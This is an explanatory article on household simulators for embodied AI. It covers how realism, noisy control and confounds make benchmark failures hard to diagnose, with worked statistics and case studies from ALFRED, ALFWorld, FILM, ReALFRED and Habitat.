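# Realism and diagnosability in household simulators for embodied AI

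## Household simulators and why their scores are hard to interpret

A household simulator is software that models a home in 3D, shows it to an agent, and computes the results of the agent's actions. Researchers in embodied AI, the study of AI systems that act through a physical or virtual body, use these simulators to train and test programs that control robots. Well-known examples are ALFRED, iGibson, and BEHAVIOR-1K. ALFRED gives an agent written instructions for chores in simulated rooms. In iGibson, a simulated robot drives through homes and can collide with furniture. BEHAVIOR-1K is a large collection of everyday activities, such as cooking bacon.

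Researchers work in simulation for practical reasons. According to *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), real robots run no faster than real time, can hurt people and break things, and are expensive to operate, and other laboratories cannot easily recreate the conditions of an experiment. A simulator can reset the same kitchen to the same state thousands of times. Agents have meanwhile become much better. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6-Astra on twelve simulated benchmarks. With demonstrations and extra steps, the model exceeded 95% success on several of them, but the long household activities of BEHAVIOR were among the settings with the lowest success. Raising a low score requires knowing what caused it, and the score alone rarely shows this, because an agent can fail in many ways in a realistic home and most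 of them result in the same score of zero.

### What a simulator consists of

A household simulator has five main parts. The scene assets are the 3D models of rooms, furniture and objects. A physics engine computes how the state of the world changes, and a renderer turns that state into camera images. *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) treats these two as the core of any simulator. The agent interface determines what the agent can sense and which commands it can give. A task checker compares the state of the home with the goal.

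The assets need more than shape and colour, because the objects in an ordinary 3D scan can't move. For the apartment in Habitat 2.0, artists spent more than 900 hours building 92 objects and laying out the rooms. They gave each object a mass, a friction value and a simplified outline for detecting collisions, and added hinges or sliding joints to things like fridges and drawers. To simulate chores, *BEHAVIOR* (2021), the forerunner of BEHAVIOR-1K, also requires a simulator to track temperature, wetness and cleanliness, generate valid starting states, and check goal predicates, which are statements about the final state such as "the jar is inside the cabinet".

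A benchmark is narrower than a simulator. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark as a set of tasks with a fixed interface, reset procedure and scoring rule. An episode is one attempt at one task from one starting state. The usual headline number is the success rate, the share of episodes that end with every goal condition met.

In one example episode in Habitat 2.0, a simulated Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm, reaches for a bowl on a counter. At each step, the policy, the program that chooses actions, receives small colour and depth images from cameras on the head and arm, along with the arm's joint angles. It outputs a displacement for the gripper of at most 1.5 centimetres. A solver converts the new gripper position into angles for the arm's seven joints, and a controller drives the joint motors toward those angles. The physics engine then advances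 the world by four steps of 1/120 of a second each, testing for collisions between the simplified outlines, and the renderer draws one new image from the detailed models. The checker then marks the episode as failed if the accumulated contact force on the robot has passed a threshold or the robot has picked up the wrong object, and as successful if the arm is back in its resting position with the bowl. Each full step covers a thirtieth of a second, and the robot has 200 of these steps to finish.

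The simulation simplifies some of the physics. When the gripper comes within 15 centimetres of an object and the policy sends a "grip" signal, the nearest object snaps into the gripper without the gripper actually closing on it, and it never slips out. In longer tasks, the arm moves under dynamic simulation, in which the engine computes forces, joint torques and contacts at every step, while the base moves under kinematic simulation, which shifts a body straight to its next pose without computing forces. Szot and colleagues chose the snapping grasp because they regarded real grasping as an open research problem that should mature separately before being built into a house-sized task.

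The checker also involves choices. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* points out that in BEHAVIOR-1K's bacon activity, food counts as cooked once its temperature has exceeded a threshold, so burned bacon counts too.

### Four kinds of realism

People call a simulator realistic for at least four reasons. Visual fidelity is how closely its images resemble camera images of real rooms. Physical fidelity is how closely simulated motion, contact and object changes match those in the real world. Realism of motor control depends on the commands available to the agent. It may have to use low-level control, sending commands to joints, wheels and grippers many times a second, or it may call action primitives, which are ready-made actions such as "pick up the cup" that the simulator or a fixed controller carries out. Task realism depends on whether the chores, and the way the simulator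 checks them, match what people want done at home.

A designer can raise one of these and leave the rest low. The original Habitat used scans of real buildings, but its agent was a cylinder that moved forward 25 centimetres or turned 10 degrees. Habitat 2.0 added an arm and movable objects, but its goals are pairs of 3D coordinates, which no resident would use. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, describe a "magic pointer" that lets an agent select an object on the screen and leaves the handling to the simulator, even in a detailed room. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Embodied AI*, compared nine simulators. They counted only scenes and physics as realism, and classed the controller and available actions as "interactivity". In their comparison, only ThreeDWorld offered cloth and fluids, but its rooms came from game-style models, while Habitat had scanned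 rooms and no physics features.

The claim that "realism made the agents fail" is therefore too vague to test. An experimenter has to change one kind of realism at a time. *ENACT* (2025) does this for images by comparing how vision-language models perform at several levels of image realism in the BEHAVIOR simulator.

### Diagnosability and confounds

Diagnosability is how well a benchmark's results show what caused a failure. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible causes of a single failed episode: recognising objects, spatial reasoning, understanding the instruction, long-range planning, handling objects, low-level control, physical contact, unsafe behaviour, and errors in the simulator itself. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, or between an agent that failed at step two and one that failed at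 step twenty. Simulator errors are especially hard to identify because they look the same as the agent's behaviour in the record of an episode.

A high success rate can also hide that a robot cannot see. When Szot and colleagues removed the cameras from their picking robot and left it able to sense only its own joints, it still succeeded 78% of the time in unfamiliar room layouts. It had learned to feel its way slowly toward the target coordinates, but it exceeded the force limit twice as often as a sighted robot and took the wrong object three times as often.

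A confound is a second factor that varies along with the one under study, so that either could explain the result. In the same experiments, a learned policy picked up objects 91.7% of the time from furniture it had trained on and only 52.7% of the time from new furniture. Unfamiliarity is confounded with shape here, because the new pieces included a shelf and an armchair, which are cramped and leave the arm less room. A conventional motion planner with perfect knowledge of the scene's geometry and a perfect arm also did worse on the new furniture, falling from 77.0% to 60.7%. The planner had no training, so unfamiliarity can't explain its drop. Part of the learned policy's drop therefore probably comes from the furniture's shape. How large a part is hard to say, since tight spaces may hurt a learned policy more than a planner.

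That planner had two oracle components, which replace parts of an agent with the simulator's correct answers. With ordinary depth sensing and a normal controller instead, it succeeded 70.2% of the time on familiar furniture. Perfect sensing and control raised that by about seven points, so the 23% of episodes that still failed must have failed for some other reason.

### Two agents with the same score

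A made-up example shows why such substitutions are useful. Agent A chooses a correct plan in 40% of episodes and carries out its plans without error in 90%. Agent B has the reverse profile, with 90% for planning and 40% for execution. If the two abilities are independent, the success rate is their product:

- Agent A: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36
- Agent B: 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36

Running more episodes will not distinguish the agents, because both scores converge to 36%. Yet A mainly needs better planning, while B needs better execution. Perfect execution would raise A's score only to 40%, whereas planning as well as B would raise it to 81%.

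A test with perfect execution separates them at once. If action primitives that always work carry out every plan, A scores 40% and B scores 90%, and a dozen or so episodes per agent will usually be enough to see the difference. (Handing both agents a correct plan and testing only the execution would work equally well, with the scores swapped.)

The multiplication is valid only if execution is equally likely to succeed whether the plan is right or wrong. For these two agents, violating this assumption would change the score fairly little. A's score would drop to 30% if all its execution failures fell on good plans, and rise to 40% if none did. But an agent that plans correctly 50% of the time and executes successfully 50% of the time could score anywhere from 0 to 50%.

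Real failures depend on one another. Szot and colleagues trained separate skills for driving, picking, placing and opening, then chained them together and found "hand-off problems". The robot would park where its arm could not do the task, open a drawer only partway, or knock away an object it needed later. The next skill then failed because of the state the previous skill had left. Poor parking also left the cameras badly placed, so a motion planner that relied on them produced wrong plans, which would look like planning errors in a log.

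### Long chores and second chances

Most chores take many steps, and small error rates compound. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the agent finishes the whole task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). An agent with no conspicuous weakness can therefore also score 36%. To finish 90% of such chores, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. In the Habitat 2.0 tidying task, where the robot puts five objects back in their places, success fell steadily as the number of required interactions grew, even when an oracle handled navigation.

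This calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the whole chore. Suppose instead that the agent notices every failed step and gets one more try with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the 20-step chore about 95% of the time. Current agents do recover. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that allowing GPT-6-Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps more than doubled its success on Bench2Dex, a benchmark for robot hands. But some mistakes can't be retried. In a different benchmark, a peg slipped from the robot's grasp and fell to the floor, where the model judged it out of reach and gave up. In a BEHAVIOR canning task, a jar tilted during a later movement and fell, which undid finished work. The figure of 0.36 therefore applies when mistakes can't be repaired, but it is too low for an agent that catches and corrects its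 errors.

### How noisy control hides progress

Unreliable execution also makes real improvements hard to detect. Suppose execution succeeds only 30% of the time. If a laboratory raises its agent's planning success rate from 80% to 90%, the overall score rises only from 24% to 27%.

The standard formula for comparing two success rates p₁ and p₂ gives the number of independent episodes each agent needs:

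n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing 24% from 27% takes about 3,300 episodes per agent. With perfect execution, the rates become 80% and 90%, and about 200 episodes per agent are enough. For distinguishing 0.6 from 0.7, the formula gives 353 trials per policy, close to the roughly 356 reported in *Physical AI* (2026).

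Most of the increase comes from the gap, which shrinks to three tenths of its size. Because the formula squares the gap, this alone multiplies the requirement by eleven. The rest comes from the larger random scatter of scores around 25%.

| Execution succeeds | Score before | Score after | Episodes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% | about 200 |
| 70% | 56% | 63% | about 770 |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | about 1,500 |
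| 30% | 24% | 27% | about 3,300 |
| 10% | 8% | 9% | about 12,000 |

Common practice is far from these numbers. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, runs ten episodes per task. It warns that near 50% success this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way on each task, and it recommends at least 100 episodes for differences under ten points. Tests on physical robots also tend to be small. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), which still leaves an 11% probability that the second policy is better.

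Running thousands of episodes also takes time, and detailed physics makes each one slower. The tidying task in Habitat 2.0 allows 5,000 steps per episode, so 3,300 full-length episodes take 16.5 million steps. Habitat 2.0 runs at 510 steps per second in a single process while the robot handles objects, so the simulation would take nine hours. It would take 38 days at 5 steps per second, the lowest speed that Szot and colleagues list for ThreeDWorld. The comparison is rough because, as they caution, the speeds were measured on different hardware and in different scenes. Neither figure includes the time the agent spends computing its actions.

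Better statistical methods can reduce the number of episodes a comparison needs. One method is to start both agents from identical states and compare them pair by pair. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that detecting a twenty-point difference this way takes 57 matched pairs, whereas the formula for unmatched episodes gives about 94 per agent if the success rates are 40% and 60%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) stops a comparison as soon as there is enough evidence, which cut the number of trials by up to 70%. It also finds that scoring partial progress distinguishes two policies faster than recording only success or failure. Even a 70% reduction would leave about 1,000 of the 3,300 episodes, five times the number needed with perfect execution.

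The formula also assumes that episodes are independent, which holds only if the simulator resets the home between episodes. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot jobs, each job starts in the state the earlier ones left behind. The paper notes that counting those jobs as separate observations would understate the uncertainty, and that each whole run should count as one observation.

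### Whether realism is to blame

The case that realism hinders diagnosis rests mainly on these calculations. Contact physics and low-level control add causes of failure, which lower the score and make improvements elsewhere show up less in it. They also slow down every episode. On this view, a benchmark meant to measure planning should use reliable action primitives rather than make the agent control a gripper. *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in a 3D simulator, takes a related approach. The simulator has exact information about which objects are inside, behind or touching others, so *ESI-Bench* can compare an agent that explores for itself with one that receives fixed views. This comparison separates errors of perception from errors in choosing where to look.

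One objection to simple simulators is that they may test the wrong thing. Batra and colleagues recommend that agents work from realistic sensors and that objects move only when forces act on them. They want to score the complete system from camera to motor, partly because planning methods tested in isolation often start from different inputs and so cannot be compared. Ready-made actions can also do some of the agent's work for it. The action primitives in *BEHAVIOR* rely internally on information that the robot's sensors do not provide. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a "clean table" command, which means the agent no longer has to choose a tool, wipe or regrasp, although the task was supposed to test those skills. The same survey suggests that a simulator should reproduce whichever physical effects decide whether a task is feasible. That is sensible, but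 it requires the designer to know in advance which effects those are.

Results from physical robots give the reply some support. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports zero-shot trials in which GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, in line with its simulated results, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. A simulator in which parts snap together could not have predicted those failures. Lai and colleagues point out that a scoring procedure can be perfectly repeatable and still measure something other than the intended ability, and this applies to a clean 200-episode planning test as much as to any other.

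A deeper difficulty is that the line between planning and execution depends on the simulator. In a detailed simulated apartment from the same study, GPT-6-Astra had to fetch bacon from the refrigerator to make breakfast. It pulled the door open and held it with one arm, but from where the robot stood, the open door blocked the other arm. When it let go of the handle to reach inside, the door swung shut. The researchers attributed the failure to planning, because the model had planned for the gripper and the handle but not for where the rest of the robot's body needed to be. A simulator with a reliable "open" command would have missed this error and given full marks, because the written plan, "open the refrigerator, take out the bacon", is correct. This is one episode, and the researchers describe their evidence as qualitative.

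## ALFRED: written instructions in simulated rooms

In ALFRED, the simulator handles the physical part of a chore. To open a refrigerator, the agent issues one command and marks the refrigerator in its camera image, without having to pull a handle or keep an arm clear of the door. It still has to understand the instruction, find things, and do the steps in a workable order. Early agents failed almost every task, so a low score can be hard to interpret even when contact physics and motor control are not involved.

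Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) built the *ALFRED* benchmark on AI2-THOR, a simulator that runs on the Unity game engine. According to *AI2-THOR* (2017), 3D artists modelled the simulator's 120 near-photorealistic rooms by hand from reference photos. There are 30 each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. Every episode takes place in a single room.

### Tasks, actions and scores

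ALFRED has seven types of task. In three of them, the agent puts an object somewhere, puts two objects of the same kind somewhere, or puts an object into a movable container and sets the container down. In three others, it must clean, heat or cool an object before placing it, and in the last it examines an object under a lamp. Each task comes with a goal, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", and step-by-step directions. Crowd workers wrote 25,743 sets of these instructions while watching videos of 8,055 demonstrations. The demonstrations average 50 actions and were produced by a planning program with complete knowledge of the room, whereas the agent sees only its camera view.

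At each step the agent chooses one of 13 actions. Five move the agent or tilt its camera, seven act on objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off and slice), and one ends the episode. For each object action, the agent must also produce a pixel mask marking where the object appears in the image. The simulator compares the mask with the true outlines of the objects in view and acts on the one that matches best. This is harder than naming an object, because the agent has to locate it, but much easier than grasping it. An episode also ends after 1,000 steps or once more than ten actions have failed, for example because the agent walked into a wall or tried to pick up a countertop.

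Besides the success rate, Shridhar and colleagues report a goal-condition score, which gives partial credit for the share of goal conditions that hold at the end. The task "put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and moves a cold slice to the counter gets 50%. A second version of each score accounts for efficiency, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration earns half the credit.

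The first agent was a neural network that learned to copy the demonstrations. In the test set, it completed 4.0% of tasks in rooms it had trained in and 0.4% in new rooms. A simpler variant completed 0.5% in new rooms. These new-room rates amount to six to eight successes in 1,529 episodes. Five people controlling the agent with a keyboard and mouse, under the same restrictions, completed 91% of 100 sampled tasks in the new rooms. The instructions and commands were therefore good enough, and most of the failures must come from the agent.

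Partial credit did little to narrow this down. The agent met 7.0% of goal conditions in new rooms, while versions that received no images or no instructions each met 6.6%, so a score of 7% is hardly evidence that an agent can use images or instructions. Shridhar and colleagues explain that the version without images followed the written directions and had memorised masks for objects such as microwaves, which tend to appear in the middle of the picture.

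### Starting the agent partway through a task

Shridhar and colleagues therefore also tested parts of tasks separately. An ALFRED task contains 7.5 sub-goals on average, such as going to the potato, picking it up, or heating it. In the sub-goal test, the simulator replays the expert's actions up to the start of one sub-goal, which the agent then has to complete. An early mistake can't keep the agent from reaching later sub-goals, so each kind of sub-goal gets its own score.

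The agent's scores varied widely across sub-goals. In new rooms, it scored 92% for cooling and 89% for heating, but only 22% for going to a place, 21% for picking up an object and 12% for slicing. These scores are weighted by efficiency, so the actual completion rates were somewhat higher. Heating is easy because microwaves look much alike and the procedure is the same for every kind of food. An agent without any language input scored 86% on heating.

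Multiplying these scores gives a rough idea of what held the agent back. Putting a hot potato on the counter takes three trips, one pick-up, one heating and one placement (46%):

0.22³ × 0.21 × 0.89 × 0.46 ≈ 0.0009

That is about one success in 1,100 attempts. Perfect navigation would raise the success rate to 8.6%, compared with only 0.4% for perfect picking up of objects, mostly because the task requires the agent to navigate three times. The calculation treats the steps as independent, and the efficiency weighting makes the estimate too low. But it explains how an agent that is good at several household skills can still complete almost no tasks.

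The sub-goal test has a bias in the opposite direction, because the agent always starts where the expert left off. The expert has already stopped in a sensible place and opened the right drawer, whereas an agent working alone may arrive at a bad angle or with the wrong object in its hand. The hand-off problems that Szot and colleagues found between separately trained skills therefore don't appear in this test. It measures what an agent can do from a good position, which suits researchers who want to study one skill. *DAIL* (2025), for example, uses only the "go to" part of ALFRED, because it studies low-level behaviour, not planning.

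### Giving FILM the correct answers

Another way to locate a failure is to run the whole task with some of the agent's parts replaced by oracle components, which requires an agent with separate parts. Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021) built one called *FILM* ("Following Instructions in Language with Modular Methods"). In new rooms, it completed 24.5% of test tasks when given only the goal, and 26.5% when also given the step-by-step directions.

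FILM first classifies the instruction as one of the seven task types and picks out the objects it mentions. A handwritten template then turns these into a list of subtasks. For a cleaning task, the subtasks are to pick up the object, put it in the sink, turn the tap on and off, pick the object up again, and put it where it belongs. During the episode, one network segments each camera image, which means outlining and labelling the objects in it, and a second estimates depth, the distance to each point. FILM combines the two into a map of the room seen from above, with cells five centimetres wide. If the object needed for a subtask isn't on the map, another network suggests where to search. A conventional path planner then chooses the movements.

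Min and colleagues replaced the outputs of these networks with the simulator's correct answers and measured success on the validation tasks:

| What FILM receives | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Its own estimates | 24.6% | 20.1% |
| True segmentation | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| True depth | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| True segmentation and depth | 43.2% | 55.1% |
| True segmentation, depth and language parsing | 47.4% | 62.5% |

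In new rooms, true segmentation alone adds 9 points and true depth alone adds 11. Together they add 35, far more than the sum of 20, because FILM needs both the right label and the right distance to place an object on its map. If the distance to a mug is wrong, the mug appears in the wrong place, and if the label is wrong, it doesn't appear at all. In an episode where both estimates fail, correcting only one doesn't help. Assuming a correction never makes a successful episode fail, at least 15% of all episodes needed both.

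The combined gain from two improvements can also be smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose an agent fails an episode because it can't find the sink, and either better vision or a written hint about the sink's location would solve the problem. Each improvement, tested alone, would add one successful episode, but applying both would still add only one.

For this reason, no single number measures how much of FILM's failure comes from segmentation. Correcting segmentation adds 9 points when depth is poor and 24 points when depth is perfect. Someone deciding what to improve first would use the 9-point figure, or the 24-point figure if they expect better depth sensors soon. Min and colleagues tested correct language parsing only with perfect vision, where it added 7 points. It would probably add less to the ordinary agent, because many correctly understood tasks would still fail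 for visual reasons. If language errors are independent of visual ones, the gain would probably be around 3 points.

The table also shows that FILM does worse in new rooms than in familiar ones when it relies on its own vision. With all three oracles, it does much better in new rooms (62.5%) than in familiar ones (47.4%). The new rooms or their tasks must therefore be easier in some way unrelated to appearance, which is plausible because the validation set has only four new rooms. The usual comparison between familiar and new rooms thus mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty. The furniture in Habitat 2.0 created the same problem, but here the difference in difficulty hides part of the drop in performance caused by unfamiliarity.

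### Blame and cure

Min and colleagues also sorted FILM's failed episodes by type of error. The figures are shares of the failures:

| Type of error | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Target object not found | 23.3% | 26.1% |
| Instruction misunderstood | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Object inside a closed container | 18.4% | 16.2% |
| Collisions | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Failed interaction with an object | 7.0% | 8.5% |
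| Other | 25.8% | 13.7% |

Some of these failure types are symptoms with several possible causes. An agent may fail to find an object because its segmentation missed it, its field of view is narrow, or it searched the wrong part of the room. "Object inside a closed container" has a more specific cause: FILM has no procedure for searching cupboards and drawers. Perfect vision would not fix that, which is one reason 37.5% of episodes still fail with all three oracles.

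When several things go wrong in one episode, Min and colleagues count only the earliest. Language processing comes first, so a misunderstood instruction is counted as the cause even if the agent would also have crashed into a table. In new rooms, misunderstandings account for 24.5% of failures, or about 20% of all episodes. Yet correct language parsing turned only 7% of episodes from failures into successes, even with perfect vision. The other 13% presumably had a second problem. Such an error table helps identify what goes wrong, but it can overstate what fixing one part would achieve.

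### ALFWorld: the same chores in text

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs ALFRED's rooms with a text version that removes images and movement. The text version is built on TextWorld, an engine for text games. The agent reads a sentence listing the numbered objects in front of it, for example a mug and two tomatoes on a table, and replies with a command like "put mug 1 on desk 2". Heating something in a microwave, which takes several actions in ALFRED, is a single command. ALFWorld covers six of ALFRED's seven task types and leaves out slicing and movable containers.

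Because both versions describe the same rooms, an agent can be trained in one and tested in the other. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent called BUTLER on the text games. To run it in the 3D rooms, they added an object detector that turns each camera image into a sentence, and a controller that turns each command into movements using a ready-made map. In new rooms, BUTLER completed 35% of tasks in text but only 10% in 3D. When an oracle identified objects correctly and moved the agent instantly to its destination, BUTLER completed 26% in 3D.

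Perception and navigation together therefore account for a loss of 16 points, although the experiment can't separate their effects because the oracle replaced both at once. The oracle's 26% is still 9 points below the 35% in text. Shridhar and colleagues attribute this gap partly to physical limits that the text games ignore, such as whether a large pot fits into a microwave. They also mention missed detections and collisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the oracle, which has neither problem.

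The 9-point gap is uncertain. Each score comes from 134 tasks, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance if the two sets of results were independent. The researchers also picked the best of eight trained agents by its text score, which tends to inflate that score. In a separate experiment with the same kind of oracle, the best text-trained agent reached 34.3% in the new 3D rooms, almost the same as the 35% from the text games. The 16 points for perception and navigation are more certain.

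The largest loss is in the text games, where BUTLER failed 65% of the time with no images to interpret and no furniture to avoid. Better vision and movement therefore could not have raised its 10% success rate in the 3D rooms much above a third, although that 10% alone could suggest that the graphics were the main problem.

Text was also useful for training. Training ran at 6.1 episodes per second in text and 0.9 in 3D. After 50,000 episodes each, the agents were tested in 3D with oracle perception and movement. In new rooms, the text-trained agent completed 34.3% of tasks, while one trained entirely in 3D completed 23.1%. In familiar rooms, the 3D-trained agent did better, completing 33.6% compared with 27.1% for the text-trained agent. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that the 3D-trained agent overfitted to its training rooms.

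### ReALFRED: scanned homes

In *ReALFRED*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2024) moved ALFRED's tasks into scans of 150 real homes, which they made with colour cameras and a depth sensor. Designers separated the movable objects from the background so that an agent could pick them up, and added textures for changes such as a clean object becoming dirty. The seven task types and the scoring stayed the same.

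Kim and colleagues retrained existing ALFRED agents on the new homes. MOCA and ABP learn by copying demonstrations, as the first ALFRED agent did, while HLSM, FILM and CAPEAM build a map. The table compares their success in new environments. The ALFRED scores come from Min and colleagues, except for CAPEAM's, which *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) lists.

| Agent | Method | ALFRED | ReALFRED |
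|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA | Copies demonstrations | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| ABP | Copies demonstrations | 15.4% | 3.5% |
| HLSM | Builds a map | 16.3% | 0.5% |
| FILM | Builds a map | 24.5–26.5% | 2.2% |
| CAPEAM | Builds a map | 43.7% | 2.9% |

Every agent's success rate fell by more than half, and their ranking changed. CAPEAM, by far the best of the five on ALFRED, fell behind ABP. People completed 85% of a sample of tasks, close to the 91% in ALFRED.

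The drop in the table could come from the more realistic images, but it could also come from the size or layout of the homes, which changed at the same time. An average ALFRED room has 21 square metres of floor, and an average ReALFRED home has 67, spread over several rooms with narrow doorways between them. The ReALFRED homes also contain more obstacles and more kinds of objects.

There is good evidence that size and layout matter. ABP succeeded in 5.5% of tasks in the smaller scanned homes and 1.8% in the larger ones. Size also mattered within ALFRED, where FILM completed 26.7% of tasks in small rooms and 15.2% in large ones. Kim and colleagues plotted ABP's collisions in two large homes and found that they clustered around the doorways. Doorways also explain why the map-building agents were affected most. FILM and CAPEAM draw obstacles larger than they are on their maps so the agent keeps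 its distance from furniture. This works in a single room, but it can close off a narrow door and trap the agent in the room where it started.

Navigation explains only part of the drop. Kim and colleagues counted how often ABP visited all the places a task required, whether or not it then handled the objects correctly. It did so in 84.8% of ALFRED episodes and 59.2% of ReALFRED episodes. That decline alone should have cut its success rate from 15.4% to about 11%, but its rate on the same ReALFRED tasks was 4.2%. Some of the extra loss may come from appearance, since an agent that has reached the right table must still recognise the object and mark its pixels. Size may also contribute, because collisions on the way use up the ten permitted errors.

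Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of appearance by testing ABP on tasks that stay within one room of a scanned home. A version trained on ALFRED's artificial images completed none of them. It completed 0.33% when image-translation software made the scans look more like ALFRED, and a version trained on the scans completed 2.61%. These percentages match 0, 1 and 8 successes in 306 episodes. Training in the scanned homes probably helps, but the apparent benefit of the translation software rests on a single episode. The version trained on scans had also practised in larger homes with similar layouts, so the test still doesn't separate appearance from size and layout. Rendering the same rooms in both visual styles would separate them. Another option would be to run FILM in the scanned homes with true segmentation and depth, which would remove the effect of appearance and leave that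 of size.

### ALFRED and ALFWorld in 2025 and 2026

The results of FILM, BUTLER and the agents in ReALFRED are now out of date, but ALFRED is still far from solved. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that the best score in new rooms was then 36%. *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.6% with step-by-step directions and 44.8% with the goal alone. AtomTree, which plans with the general-purpose language model DeepSeek-V3 and does no training on ALFRED tasks, reaches 41.2% from the goal alone. In 2025, FLARE, which shows a language model a few examples, reached 32.6%. All of these scores are about half the human score or less.

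Small differences between these scores are unreliable, because with 1,529 test episodes a score near 45% is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way. When Gong and colleagues reran CAPEAM with only the goal, they got 40.4%, compared with the published 43.7%. Some researchers also change the test. *AgentSpec* (2026) uses seven ALFRED tasks and gives the agent a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres, so the agent has less to recognise itself.

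Planning now seems to be a large part of the problem. Zhai and colleagues sorted FLARE's failures in familiar rooms by the length of the correct plan. For plans of up to seven steps, planning errors made up 39% of failures and failed interactions 35%. For longer plans, planning errors made up 69%. Zhai and colleagues also added three features to a simple planner, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged, and raised the success rate on validation tasks in new rooms from 14.0% to 42.4%. The largest gain, from 24.7% to 40.2%, came from a short record of the objects seen and the actions already taken. Without it, when the agent had washed a lettuce and its next job was to put "the washed lettuce" in the refrigerator, the planner could plan to wash it again. Changing one part of the agent revealed this weakness, which is the kind Agent A had in the earlier example.

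ALFWorld scores have risen much higher. In 2025, a language model with 7 billion parameters reached 90.8% after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1% for a model of the same size. Scores for models without such training vary widely. *VICT* (2026) lists 48.0% for GPT-4o and 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older models. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 solved 96% of the simplest tasks with a standard prompt, but none that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or a lamp. Its overall score rose from 20% to 66% when it ran in an agent that learns from its earlier attempts. The zeros probably came more from trouble with the particular commands than from an inability to plan.

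The current scores of 96% in text and 48% in 3D come from different agents, and ALFWorld lacks some of ALFRED's harder tasks. FILM, for instance, completed only 2% of the tasks with movable containers in new rooms. The gap therefore can't simply be attributed to vision and movement, unlike the gap for BUTLER, which was one agent tested in two versions of the same tasks.

High scores on the text games do not require a language model. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that solves all 134 ALFWorld games in new rooms without one. The script visits cupboards, tables and other places in a fixed order, starting with those where the target object was most common in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there. Once it has the object, it carries out a standard sequence for the task type. It needs 9.7 steps on average.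 The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solves only 90.3% of the games. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues had found that an agent with no feedback at all scored zero, and concluded that memorising sequences of actions was hopeless, but the script's fixed routine succeeds with just one check per stop.

An agent may not need the room's description to learn that fact. BUTLER had to compose its own commands, but many newer agents receive a list of currently possible commands. If "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list, there is a bowl in cabinet 4. Chen and Chen tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning, which solved 91.8% of the games. When they deleted every description, it still solved 74.6%. When they kept the descriptions but added false "take" commands to the list, it solved 83.6%. With both changes, it solved only 23.9%. The model can use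 either source, and we can't tell from the ordinary success rate which one it relies on.

Chen and Chen also made 30% of the object commands fail without any visible effect. The model immediately repeated a failed command in only 13 of 403 cases, yet its success rate fell only to 87.3%, because it usually discovered the problem later, when the next command was impossible. A false hint about the object's location lowered the success rate more, by 27 points. Chen and Chen acknowledge that false commands and silent failures never occurred in training, so the model may have done worse because they were unfamiliar. They propose training a second model on the altered games. If it did well there, inexperience would explain much of the first model's trouble.

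## iGibson and Habitat: navigation with simple and detailed physics

An ALFRED agent moves in fixed steps, and the simulator handles the mechanics of its body. A real robot's wheels can slip and its legs can stumble. In iGibson and Habitat, researchers can simulate a robot's movement with or without this physics while keeping the task the same. In a large 2022 experiment, robots trained without the physics navigated better than those trained with it, even in tests that included it. Because this result is about training, it has limited bearing on how to interpret a low test score.

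### What Habitat and iGibson simulate

In the original 2019 Habitat, nothing in the scanned buildings can move, and an agent that walks into a wall slides along it. Because this takes little computation, Savva and colleagues could render about 4,000 small images per second in one process, and over 10,000 with five processes sharing a graphics card. They used this speed to repeat a comparison between learned navigation and classical methods that build a map. The classical methods had done better in earlier work, which used about five million training steps. After 75 million steps, the learned agents began to overtake them. A slow simulator can thus make a good method look bad by limiting the agent's practice.

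In Habitat 2.0, Szot and colleagues still prioritized speed over simulating a wide range of physical effects. They left out liquids, cloth, cutting and melting, and the simulator skips physics updates for objects far from the robot. They list 1,400 steps per second for Habitat 2.0, compared with 100 for iGibson, although Habitat 2.0 slows down when the robot handles objects.

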